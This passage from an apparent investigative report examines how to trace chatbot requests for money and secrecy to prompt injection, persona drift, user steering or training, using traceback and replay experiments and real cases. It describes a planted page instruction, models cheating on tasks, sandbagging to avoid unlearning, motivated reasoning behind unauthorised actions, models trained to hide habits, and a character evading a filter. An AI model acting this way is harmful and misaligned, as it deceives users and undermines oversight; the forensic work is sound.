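The investigator can reduce the number of calculations by scoring whole sources rather than passages. Mara's context has five sources: the operator's instructions with her character's description, the memory, the husband's messages, her own earlier replies and the travel page. These have only 32 combinations, so exact Shapley values take 32 calculations. The results would be rough, because a model would be continuing a strange conversation when one speaker is missing. But they could show whether the page influenced the reply more than the conversation did, which a ranking of single passages can't.

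The investigator should score each element of a request in the reply where it first appears. Mara mentions her debt and the sum at turn 58, before the request at turn 60. Even if the page supplied both details, removing it would barely affect the request, because her earlier reply still contains them. Kim and colleagues observed something similar in agents. When their software cleaned a page but left the agent's later reasoning in place, 1.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.29% when it also deleted the reasoning. It also helps to score only the words that matter, since a message that introduced a pet name will raise the probability of any reply that uses it.

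An incomplete context can shift blame to the wrong person. If the archived page lacks the planted text, TracLLM and AttnTrace will still return their top five passages from the remaining text. Many of these would probably be the husband's messages, so an injection would look like user steering.

### Influence without malice

A high score is evidence that a passage influenced the reply, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this. Google's AI search answers once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. TracLLM traced this advice to a Reddit comment that was a joke, not an attack. In the *Andor* example, the honest passage and the planted instruction would receive about the same Shapley value, because either could produce the answer.

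The travel page could score highly because it brought up money, and so could the husband's question about whether Mara was in trouble, because it invited a story. To blame an outsider, the investigator has to read the passage and find something an innocent author would have no reason to include, such as an instruction addressed to AI systems or the payee's account number.

The fault may lie outside the context. Suppose training has given the model a habit of asking for money when users complain about their marriages. The husband's complaint would then get a high score, though the defect is in the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the reply's probability with no context, since a high value would point to the model itself. This test would miss a habit that needs a cue, because the request would be improbable without the complaint.

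### How often the methods blame innocent text

None of the five studies measured how often these methods attribute a harmful reply to text that did not cause it. An investigator needs to know that error rate before relying on any of them.

If a reply came entirely from the model's training, TracLLM and AttnTrace would always return passages that had not caused it. The AttnTrace paper reports a related test, in which the method chose three passages for DataSentinel to check. DataSentinel had flagged every clean document when it read the whole text, but only 6% when it read the three passages. It also missed up to 21% of the contaminated documents. However, the clean documents had led to ordinary answers, not harmful ones.

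PromptLocate's low error rate on product reviews was measured on sets that always contained an injection. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on ordinary tasks, where it did little damage, but did not separately test it on agents that had gone wrong without an injection. They warn against treating a low score for the user's request as a sign of attack, because a confused agent can also produce one.

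Yao and colleagues came closest to testing AgentTracer on deviations that no injection caused. They checked 394 arrows in graphs built from 100 logs without any injection. In 25 of these, the agent had departed from the user's request, and AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of the other 369 (3.52%) as deviations. But they did not run the full trace on these logs, so it is unknown whether AgentTracer would have traced any of the 25 real deviations to a web page.

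If injections are rare, even a low error rate could make most flags false. If 20 out of 1,000 complaints about requests for money came from planted text, and AttnTrace and DataSentinel together performed as they did on the test documents, they would correctly flag 16 to 20 cases and wrongly flag about 59. The true error rate for such complaints could be higher or lower. To measure it, researchers would need to collect conversations in which a chatbot asked for money after reading a harmless page, and count how often each method flagged the page.

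## Replaying the conversation with parts changed

Context traceback keeps Mara's words fixed and calculates how much each passage affected their probability. In a replay, the model writes new replies. The investigator restores the context from some point in the conversation, runs the model many times and counts how often it asks for money. The investigator then changes one thing, such as the travel page, and repeats the runs and the count. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change affected how often the model asks for money.

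### Setting up the experiment

To test the page's effect, the investigator should remove it, restart the conversation at turn 52, when the model opened it, and have the model write all of Mara's later replies again. By turn 60 Mara has already told the husband that she owes 200 dollars, so removing the page at that point would change little.

The husband's later messages may then no longer fit. At turn 57 he asked whether Mara was in trouble, which would be odd if the new Mara had spent five turns happily planning a weekend away. The investigator can keep his messages word for word and accept some awkward exchanges, or have a second model play him. Keeping his messages may make the new conversation more like the old one, while a simulated husband may never ask whether she is in trouble. Running both versions shows whether the result depends on this choice.

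Regenerating a single reply avoids the problem, and there is evidence that it works on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took people's conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off at a certain point, and had the new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research. Half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though the worst were wrong by a factor of about ten.

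GPT-5.2 also had trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. It rated 5.1% of the replays as looking like a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of some standard benchmarks. This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But OpenAI was using its own models and records, and few investigators have access to either.

Taking something out usually means putting something else in. If the investigator simply deletes the travel page, the husband's question about prices goes unanswered, which could affect the conversation too. A clean page of similar length with similar prices is a better substitute. Each suspected cause calls for a different change:

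| Suspected cause | Change to make before the replay |
|---|---|
| Persona drift | Replace Mara's later replies with ones closer to how she began, and keep the husband's messages |
| User steering | Reword his leading questions and promises neutrally |
| Third-party injection | Substitute a clean page, or remove a suspect memory entry |
| Training artifact | Keep the context and run it on another version of the model |
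| Operator instruction | Take out the lines of the system prompt that could have led to the request |

### Chance and the number of runs

One replay proves very little, because the model chooses words partly at random. Setting it to always choose the most probable word doesn't entirely remove the variation. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which occasionally changes which word ranks as most probable. The setting is also wrong for an investigation if the app used random sampling, since the aim is to find out how often the product would have made the request. The investigator should replay the conversation many times with the app's own settings and count how often the request appears.

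If 120 of 200 replays contain a request for money, the true rate is probably between 53% and 67% (a 95% confidence interval). If none do, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Rare requests need far more runs. If the model asks with probability p in each replay, then

P(at least one request in n replays) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each replay, the investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999. For a rare request with probability p, the number needed is about 3/p. Comparing two rare rates takes more replays. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change halves a rate of 1 in 1,000, the investigator would need about 47,000 replays of each version.

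Failing to reproduce the request is therefore poor evidence that the user made it up. If a million people had conversations like this one, a reply with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing would reach about a thousand of them, and those are the people who would complain.

When the suspected cause is an update to the model, there is a way to find rare replies with fewer runs. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, exaggerates the update. At each step, the model before the update and the model after it both give every possible next word a score, and the software samples from

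amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

where α is a positive number. This amounts to asking what the model would write if the update had gone further in the same direction. A habit that normally appears once in a million replies may then show up after far fewer. The amplified rate is not the real rate, so the method can show what kind of behaviour an update encouraged but not how many users saw it. It also requires access to both versions' scores, which usually means having their weights.

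Chance variation early in a model's reasoning can affect a reply that comes much later. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave models a number-guessing task with unreliable hints and a file they could read to cheat. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. The researchers took one of those six, kept only the first paragraph of the model's reasoning, and restarted from there 29 times. The model cheated in 25 of those runs. They tried this with only one run of Kimi K2.5, but an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was similarly sensitive to how its reasoning began.

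Mara's remark at turn 31 that she had worries of her own may have been a chance turn of this kind. An investigator can find where the request became likely by restarting the replay just before and just after each suspicious reply.

### Testing explanations against each other

The number-guessing task was practice for what its designers call model forensics, which means investigating why a model did something troubling. Their paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), covers six simulated environments in which models work as agents and do something that looks bad, such as taking forbidden shortcuts. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and list possible explanations. They then edit the prompt or the environment in ways that should produce different results depending on which explanation is right. Because nobody knows the true motive, they look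 for agreement between experiments that could go wrong in different ways.

In one of the six environments, Kimi K2 Thinking gets a small coding job that it can't finish properly without first fixing many old errors. Sometimes it bypasses the check instead. The researchers found that it did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding the effort. They were less sure whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. They found no sign that it did, but several features of the tests could have hidden such signs.

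A similar prediction could help with Mara. Suppose the archived travel page contains a hidden sentence telling AI assistants to ask their user for 200 dollars and keep it private. The investigator can change the sum on the page to 350 dollars. If Mara now asks for 350, the sum came from that sentence. If she still asks for 200, it came from somewhere else, such as the character's description or a habit of the model. This test is more informative than deleting the page, because the new sum would be hard to explain any other way.

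An edit can also change something the investigator did not intend. When Singh, Kroiz and colleagues presented the number-guessing task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 56.5% of runs instead of 76.8%. This suggests that high stakes encourage cheating, but the effect may be larger than the 20-point difference. The model's reasoning showed that the casual version had also led it to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Replacing Mara with a plain assistant could have side effects too, for example if the assistant answers so briefly that the subject of money never comes up.

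### An apparent motive that proved to be confusion

In another of these environments, a model takes a simple arithmetic test and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself. When the document reversed the rule, so that a low score had these consequences, R1 fell below 50% in only 1% of runs, which shows it could do the arithmetic.

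R1's deliberate failures may have come from confusion about what the user wanted. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly considered whether the user wanted it to do well or badly, and sometimes interpreted the document as an instruction to fail. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues made two sets of edits to remove this confusion without telling R1 to do its best. One removed a line about deployment from the user's message, marked the passage on consequences as meant for developers only, and made the document longer. The other moved the passage into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. With the edits, deliberate failure fell to 4.2%.

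A more obvious edit worked much less well. When the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. It often acknowledged the sentence and then found a reason to disregard it. If they had tried only this edit, they might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

The same edits reduced deliberate failure in OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, and the post concluded that confusion explained o3's behaviour as well. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed in the comments. In that study, o3 underperformed when the document said a high score would threaten its deployment or knowledge, but not when it described other consequences. A model that was confused about its instructions should have underperformed in both cases. The commenter also argued that some combination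 of edits can make almost any bad behaviour disappear, so removing the behaviour this way is weak evidence that it was innocent.

The researchers replied that they had designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they had not searched for a combination that worked. They also suggested that the earlier prompts might have caused a confusion specific to deployment, because those prompts opened by mentioning deployment. The commenter then produced results from prompts without that opening, and the pattern remained in many of them. The researchers accepted that this answered their objection and regretted how strongly they had worded their conclusion about o3. They still considered confusion consistent with o3's behaviour in their own environment, but far from proven.

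The case for R1 is stronger than the one for o3 because only R1's full reasoning was available, and it agreed with the experiments. Anyone investigating a companion app should expect the same dispute, since an operator could keep editing the context until the chatbot stopped asking for money or secrecy, then blame whatever the last edit removed. One safeguard is to write down the planned changes and predictions before running any replays, and to report all the results.

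### When a request has two causes

Each change so far has tested one explanation, but causes can combine. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors after it had read that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

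Changing the company's own country from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the stronger reasons for disclosure, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested the country only with everything else in place would have missed most of its effect.

In Mara's case, suppose the investigator runs 200 replays of each of four versions. The travel page either contains the hidden sentence or is a clean substitute. The model either plays Mara, with all the intimate talk that came before, or answers as a plain assistant helping the same man plan the same weekend. These numbers are invented:

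| Travel page | Role-play | Replays with a request for money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 60% |
| Clean | Yes | 2% |
| Original | No | 5% |
| Clean | No | 0% |

Removing the page lowers the rate by 58 percentage points, and removing the role-play lowers it by 55. These add up to 113 points, although there were only 60 to explain, because most of the requests needed both causes. Removing either one prevents those requests, so the sum counts them twice. The page alone accounts for 5 points and the role-play alone for 2, and the other 53 appear only when both are present.

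The Shapley value, which the traceback methods use to share credit among passages, can divide the 60 points without double counting. There are only two orders in which to add the causes, and each cause's share is the average rise in the rate when it enters:

share of the page = ½ × [(5 − 0) + (60 − 2)] = 31.5 points

share of the role-play = ½ × [(2 − 0) + (60 − 5)] = 28.5 points

The shares add up to 60, but they don't show that the page was the main cause. With two causes, the shares always differ by the same amount as the effects of each cause alone, which here are 5% and 2%. In 200 replays, that is ten requests versus four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

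The requests for money therefore usually took both drift and injection. The hidden sentence rarely worked on a plain assistant, and Mara rarely asked for money without it. An investigator who changed only the page would report an injection, and one who changed only the role-play would report drift, each with seemingly overwhelming evidence.

For prevention, the removal effects are more useful than the shares. Cleaning the page would have stopped about 97% of the requests, and ending the role-play would have stopped about 92%, so the operator could have protected this user by doing either. Neither set of numbers measures blame, because a replay cannot show that the person who hid the sentence meant to take money while the husband only wanted company.

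"Role-play" also covers several things here, including the operator's description of Mara, the husband's messages and Mara's own earlier replies. Separating their effects would take more versions of the conversation. Testing all 32 combinations of five causes, with 200 replays each, would take 6,400 replays. The investigator could start by removing each cause on its own from the full context, as well as each pair of the most suspicious causes, and test other combinations only if those results are inconclusive.

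### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking Mara why she wanted the money would be much easier, but her answer would come from the same model in the same context and would probably stay in character. She might say that she was frightened and trusted him, whether or not the idea had come from the page.

The reasons models give for their behavior often don't match its causes. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investors' email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it disclosed the problem, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had roughly three times the effect of removing the risk to investors. When Singh, Kroiz and colleagues made it rank its motives instead of listing them, it most often put human rights first, which agreed with the experiments. The form of the question therefore matters, and the experiments were needed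 to tell which form gave the more accurate answer.

A model's answer can also depend on whose behaviour the question seems to be about. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated at the guessing task, the researchers asked it in the same session whether reading the file had been legitimate, and it said yes about 80% of the time. When they presented the behaviour as someone else's, it never said yes. An investigator could likewise show Mara's transcript to a separate copy of the model, which might judge the request more harshly, though it would have no special knowledge of why the first copy made the request.

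The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the reasons Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave during a real incident, in which it took unauthorised actions against a person outside its test while describing that person as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether the facts the model cited supported this description or fitted a real person just as well, and found that many fitted both. The faulty arguments they identified all favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. If it had just been reasoning badly, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Less capable models from the same company made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability did not explain them.

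In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the person was real, and compared its answers with its actions. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered that continuing would harm a real person, but it still continued. They conclude that it was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the desired conclusion shapes the argument. They acknowledge that the model's reasoning and answers are hard to verify because both come from the model under investigation.

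The same checks could help if the records of Mara's evening include private reasoning. If that reasoning describes the 200 dollars as part of a game that the husband understands, the investigator should look for something in the log that would be likely if he thought it was a game and unlikely otherwise. His affection for Mara would be likely in either case. If he had joked about paying her imaginary bills, that would be better evidence.

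A model's predictions about its own behaviour are no more reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' choices in 200 written dilemmas with their behaviour in coding tasks where a test contradicted the instructions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but took one in 83 of 120 coding tasks. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in the dilemmas and took one in all 120 tasks. Kimi K3's accounts of what it had done were far more useful than its predictions. In 70 of the 83 cases, it clearly explained the conflict and asked for the test to be corrected.

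A denial is even weaker evidence when someone has trained the model to conceal a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden habits, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. If a thief had poisoned the training of Mara's model, they could also have trained it not to confess.

Some evidence points the other way. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made GPT-4.1 models harmful by training them on wrong answers or insecure code, then trained them back towards normal. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the harmfulness of what they wrote. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post about the study, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.90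 among its measures of harm. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, which may explain why the result differs so much from that of *AuditBench*. The result could help a developer who suspects that an update has changed a model's character. But it concerns a model's general tendencies, and the researchers leave open whether the models were examining themselves or had learned a self-description along with the harmful character.

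A model's explanation is therefore most useful as a source of ideas to test. R1's reasoning suggested that it was confused, and the edits supported this. In Mara's case, the investigator should run the replay without the travel page whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

### When the original can't be restored

Every result so far assumes that the investigator can run the same model with the same context. But the company may have retired the model, or changed it without renaming it, in which case the replay tests a different model. If the fault then appears less often, an update could have fixed it. The rate could also have fallen because the investigator started from an unusually bad reply, as in the tests where Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversations that had gone wrong. If nobody knows which model an app uses, the method that White and colleagues developed can pick the most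 likely one from a list of candidates, but it can't identify the exact version.

Missing records cause a similar problem. If the operator doesn't hand over the memory entries, a replay without them may never produce the request, which would make a stored injection look like a one-off reply. Replaying some undisputed turns can help reveal such gaps. If the original Mara teased and wrote two lines at a time, but the replayed Mara writes long, earnest paragraphs, the restored context probably lacks something important.

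Outsiders may have to estimate how common a request is from other people's conversations, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that 95% of predictions made from WildChat were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate in its products, or a factor of about 11 in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common behavior from a very rare one, but not to show whether a particular companion app asks for money twice as often as its competitors.

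Investigators also supply the tools' responses themselves, because web pages and payment tools change after the event and a replay should not send anyone real money. Google DeepMind's Gram, described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, includes an agent that turns a recorded run into a fixed environment with scripted responses, so researchers can repeat the run, changing one part at a time. The scripts have to be convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In related simulated tests, its reasoning in 89% of runs described the tools' responses as fabricated.

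The husband is the hardest part of Mara's conversation to reproduce. A model playing him has no wife or bank balance, so it may react differently. If it ends the conversation at turn 55, the request can't occur, and the rate falls for a reason unrelated to the page. The investigator can ask the husband to read some of the simulated conversations and mark where he would have answered differently. But he knows how the evening ended, and may now believe he would have been more suspicious than he was.

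## Cases from companion apps and general chatbots

The public records of real cases are much less complete than Mara's. Reporters have usually seen some of the messages but not the system prompt, the memory or the web pages that were also in the context. Without those, nobody can properly replay the conversation, but the available records can still show that some causes are much less likely than others.

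### James and the computer in the basement

The closest public match to a request for both money and secrecy is that of James, the man from upstate New York who bought a computer in 2025 to free ChatGPT. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that he spent nearly $1,000, while Michigan Public puts the figure at $900. James showed his chat logs to CNN, Gold's employer. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and where, then gave him instructions as he pasted commands into the machine.

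The idea of freeing ChatGPT appears in James's account of his own thoughts, and none of the messages Gold quotes shows ChatGPT asking to be freed. Until about June, James gave ChatGPT files of their old chats so that it could pick up where they left off. Then OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, and when it began to remember without the files, he concluded, "I need to get you out of here." The product change therefore helped prompt the purchase, though nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this.

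The secrecy has a similarly mixed origin. ChatGPT praised the story James told his wife about the Alexa-like device and supplied better wording, "an Alexa that listens better". It added, "That plays. And it buys us time." James may have thought of the excuse himself, or ChatGPT may have suggested it in an earlier message. Either way, ChatGPT turned the excuse into a joint plan to buy time.

Even the character's name came from both James and ChatGPT. ChatGPT used the word "eunoia" in a sentence and later gave it as its favourite word, and James called the chatbot "Eu". A search for the first use of the name would probably find James's message but not ChatGPT's earlier use of "eunoia".

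James now believes that an earlier conversation about AI becoming sentient set off a role-play that he did not recognise as one. If he is right, this was steering followed by drift, and the pasted files carried the character into each new session. OpenAI did not explain his case, but it has acknowledged that its safeguards can become unreliable in long conversations, and his lasted for hours at a time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT pointed Gold to training, which rewards replies that people judge to be good. These three explanations could all be true. The flattering GPT-4o update is a less likely cause, because OpenAI had withdrawn it by the end of April and James dates the change in his conversations to May.

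Gold also describes Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto whom ChatGPT persuaded, also in May, that he had discovered a major security vulnerability. James's case came to light partly because he recognised himself in a newspaper story about Brooks, so their similar delusions in the same month are weaker evidence of a fault in the model. But ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the authorities at once, while it helped James keep secrets from his wife. Whether it encouraged secrecy seems to have depended on the story each man was in, which fits drift and steering better than a fixed habit of asking for secrecy.

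An operator instruction is very unlikely, since OpenAI had no reason to want its chatbot moved to a basement. To work out how much of the behavior came from James and how much from the model, an investigator would need the conversation about sentience, the files he pasted in, and every message up to the first mention of a computer. The investigator could then replay those messages with his questions about sentience reworded and see how often ChatGPT still proposed an escape.

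### Gavalas v. Google

In this case the chatbot's operator received the money. On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California. His son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man, had died by suicide in October 2025 after talking with Google's chatbot, Gemini, for about two months.

According to the complaint, as summarised in Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, Gavalas began using Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, on 12 August 2025; Google introduced a memory of past conversations on 13 August; and Gavalas upgraded to a $250-a-month plan that gave him the Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 15 August. He had asked whether the plan would provide "true AI companionship", and Gemini allegedly encouraged him to buy it, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body*.

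The complaint alleges that Gemini adopted a persona he never requested, spoke to him as a romantic partner, and sent him on missions to obtain a body for it. It also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. That would have cut him off from the person best placed to intervene, whether or not Gemini asked him to keep a secret.

It is unclear when the persona appeared. The Miami Herald places it after the upgrade, while Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the tone changed with the voice mode. These events were three days apart, and the timing affects how to interpret the subscription recommendation. If the persona was already present on the 15th, the chatbot may have been recommending its own subscription while playing a character in love. If the persona appeared later, an ordinary assistant answered a question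 about a product, perhaps too enthusiastically.

Voice, memory and a new model all arrived within four days, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. Google could separate them by replaying the conversation with each of the three switched on or off, in all eight combinations. It could also test the sales pitch by asking Gemini the question about companionship from fresh accounts. If Gemini recommended the plan in nearly every account, the user's affection for it would explain little, and the next things to check would be the system prompt and training. If Gemini recommended the plan only after days of intimate talk, drift or steering would be more likely.

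#### Whose role-play it was

Google told reporters that the conversations were a lengthy fantasy role-play. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* leaves this out and makes the narrower claim that Gemini clarified it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint contradicts the role-play account. Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing, and that Gemini allegedly said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response".

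Both accounts may be accurate about different moments. Joel Gavalas found chat logs amounting to 2,000 printed pages. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts for an article that To Vima republished as *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*. In those transcripts, Gemini several times reminded the user that it was a language model engaged in fictitious role-play, and at times it tried to end the conversation, but the scenario then resumed.

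The best evidence of who was steering the conversation is what happened between each reminder and the return of the story. If Gavalas asked for his companion back, he was helping to keep the character going. If he changed the subject and the persona returned anyway, something else restored it, such as the memory or the earlier conversation still in the context. Calling all of it role-play does not settle who was steering, because either participant can start a role-play, and a person can be in one without knowing.

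There is some evidence that Gavalas steered the chatbot. He named it Xia, and Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* quotes him telling it, "You're not an AI, my love, you're just a person." But he wrote that less than two weeks before his death, so it doesn't establish who began the romance. The transcripts also show that he confided in Gemini about his marriage early on, then discussed whether AI could be sentient. In the drift experiments, emotional disclosure and philosophical talk about AI moved models furthest from the default assistant, so the persona could have appeared without a request from him or an instruction from Google.

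The complaint alleges that Google optimised Gemini to follow instructions and stay in character at the expense of safety, which is a training artifact in this report's terms. It also alleges that his messages raised 38 internal flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted the account. The flags are more relevant to Google's response than to the cause of the persona, but their dates would help show when the conversation changed.

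#### What the court has to decide

The legal argument has so far concerned a different question. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that claims presented as complaints about design really rest on what the chatbot wrote. Google also argued that product liability law, made for tangible goods, is poorly suited to ideas and raises difficult questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Google replied in July, describing decisions about when Gemini should refuse to respond as editorial judgments, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

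A court deciding such a motion generally takes the alleged facts as true, so a ruling either way would not establish who started the persona. If a case survives the motion, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, which could help an investigator. The most useful records would be the full context for 12 to 15 August, including the system prompts for voice and text, the first entries in memory, and the exact model that produced each reply.

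### When a company blames the user

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Chow reports that the company argued it was not liable and that Adam had "misused" the chatbot. This makes user steering, or something close to it, part of the company's legal defence.

Misusing a chatbot is different from steering it, though. A user below a product's minimum age breaks its rules by logging in, but that doesn't explain any of the model's replies. A user who openly asks for forbidden help also misuses the product, but a safe model would have refused. A user steers the model only if his messages make a harmful reply more likely, and even then the company may have been able to foresee it. A company that blames a harmful reply on misuse therefore needs the user's messages and a comparison with how the model behaves without such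 steering.

Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, asked four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds the same 30 questions on dangerous subjects, each in a new conversation. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction, and the number of harmful answers rose to 98.

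Persistence thus doubled the number of harmful answers, but half of them came without it. OpenAI objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The figures come from hard questions chosen by testers, not ordinary use, and they don't cover the model Adam used. Still, they show that a user who pushed for a harmful answer might have received one without pushing.

Google has blamed misuse in a defamation case, where that claim would be easier to test. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over false statements by Google's AI systems that he had committed serious crimes. Google answered that Starbuck purposely misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). If asking the same model version neutral questions about Starbuck many times produced the same accusations,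 deliberate prompting could not be the whole explanation. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit can continue, but the ruling does not mean the misuse account is false.

### Secrecy without a lover

A chatbot can come between a user and their family without playing a romantic character. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes a suit filed on 4 November 2026 on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. The suit alleges that over several months Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She was using AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, on a school laptop, and by March 2026 was exchanging thousands of messages a month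 with it.

A chatbot that hands out diagnoses sounds more like an overconfident adviser than a companion in love. If the allegations are right, measuring its distance from the default assistant might have shown little, and an investigator looking for a change of character could have missed the problem. The lawyers blame the model. They allege that Google's executives knew the version released in December 2025 was its most dangerous yet and rushed it out. That claim is about training or testing, and Google could check it directly by running both that model and the one before it on her conversations, up to the first advice to hide something.

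Who first proposed concealment also matters here because it changes the remedy. A developer would train the model to resist requests for help in hiding distress if the girl asked for that help, or to stop suggesting concealment if the model raised the idea.

### "No one can see us"

A character on Character.AI made a more explicit promise of secrecy. Brinsa describes a conversation between a researcher posing as a 12-year-old and a character called Kai, who gave his age as 21. The conversation is now in a public filing in the company's bankruptcy. After the platform filtered one of the messages in a sexual exchange, Kai tried to move the supposed child to a private chat and told her that "no one can see us".

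The conversation was already private in the ordinary sense, but the promise of privacy was false in another sense, since Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers. An operator instruction is hard to reconcile with Kai's offer of a way around the company's own filter, which had just intervened. The offer resembles what an adult grooming a child online might write, and a model could have learned the pattern from accounts of such conversations. It might equally have come from Kai's description, which another user may have written.

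The investigator should therefore get the description first, with the dates of any edits. If it tells Kai to seek privacy, that would largely settle the matter. If it doesn't, the investigator could send the researcher's messages to other characters on the same model. If many of them proposed a private chat after a filtered message, the behavior would come from the model or from how the platform handles filtering. For example, the software may leave a notice of the filtered message in the context, and the model may write the next line as though the character and the user had been caught.

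The researcher's messages need the same scrutiny as any user's. Testers who pose as children have good reason to continue a conversation where a child might stop, and they may ask leading questions. If a tester wrote "What if someone sees this?", Kai would have been answering a worry that the tester introduced. A real child could ask the same thing, so this would not excuse the reply, but it would change how often one should expect it.

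If Kai's private chat was to take place on another service, the investigator should check whether he gave an account name for that service. A working account belonging to the character's creator would suggest that a person had used the character to reach children, and the case would be one for the police. An invented name, or no name, would fit a model continuing a scene.

### Micky Small and the soulmate at the beach

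ChatGPT told the screenwriter Micky Small that it had been with her through lifetimes, but OPB does not report that it ever asked her for money or secrecy. Her case is useful because she firmly denies having started it. In the spring of 2025 the chatbot named itself Solara and told her that she was 42,000 years old. It then gave her a date, a time and a beach where she would meet her soulmate. Nobody came to that meeting or to a second one at a bookstore in Los Angeles.

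Small says she did not prompt role-play or tell ChatGPT about past lives. But she believes in past lives and has long been interested in New Age ideas. Even if her denial is honest, she could have steered the chatbot without noticing, through a draft, a turn of phrase or a stored memory. She has concluded that it was reflecting what she wanted to hear and expanding on it.

The dates offer some support for a cause in training. In Small's account, the persona was in place by early April, and ChatGPT told her that she was living in "spiral time". The date and the vocabulary match the wave of personas that Lopez tentatively blamed on a model update of 27 March. One more case doesn't prove that the update was to blame, particularly as spirals are also common in New Age writing.

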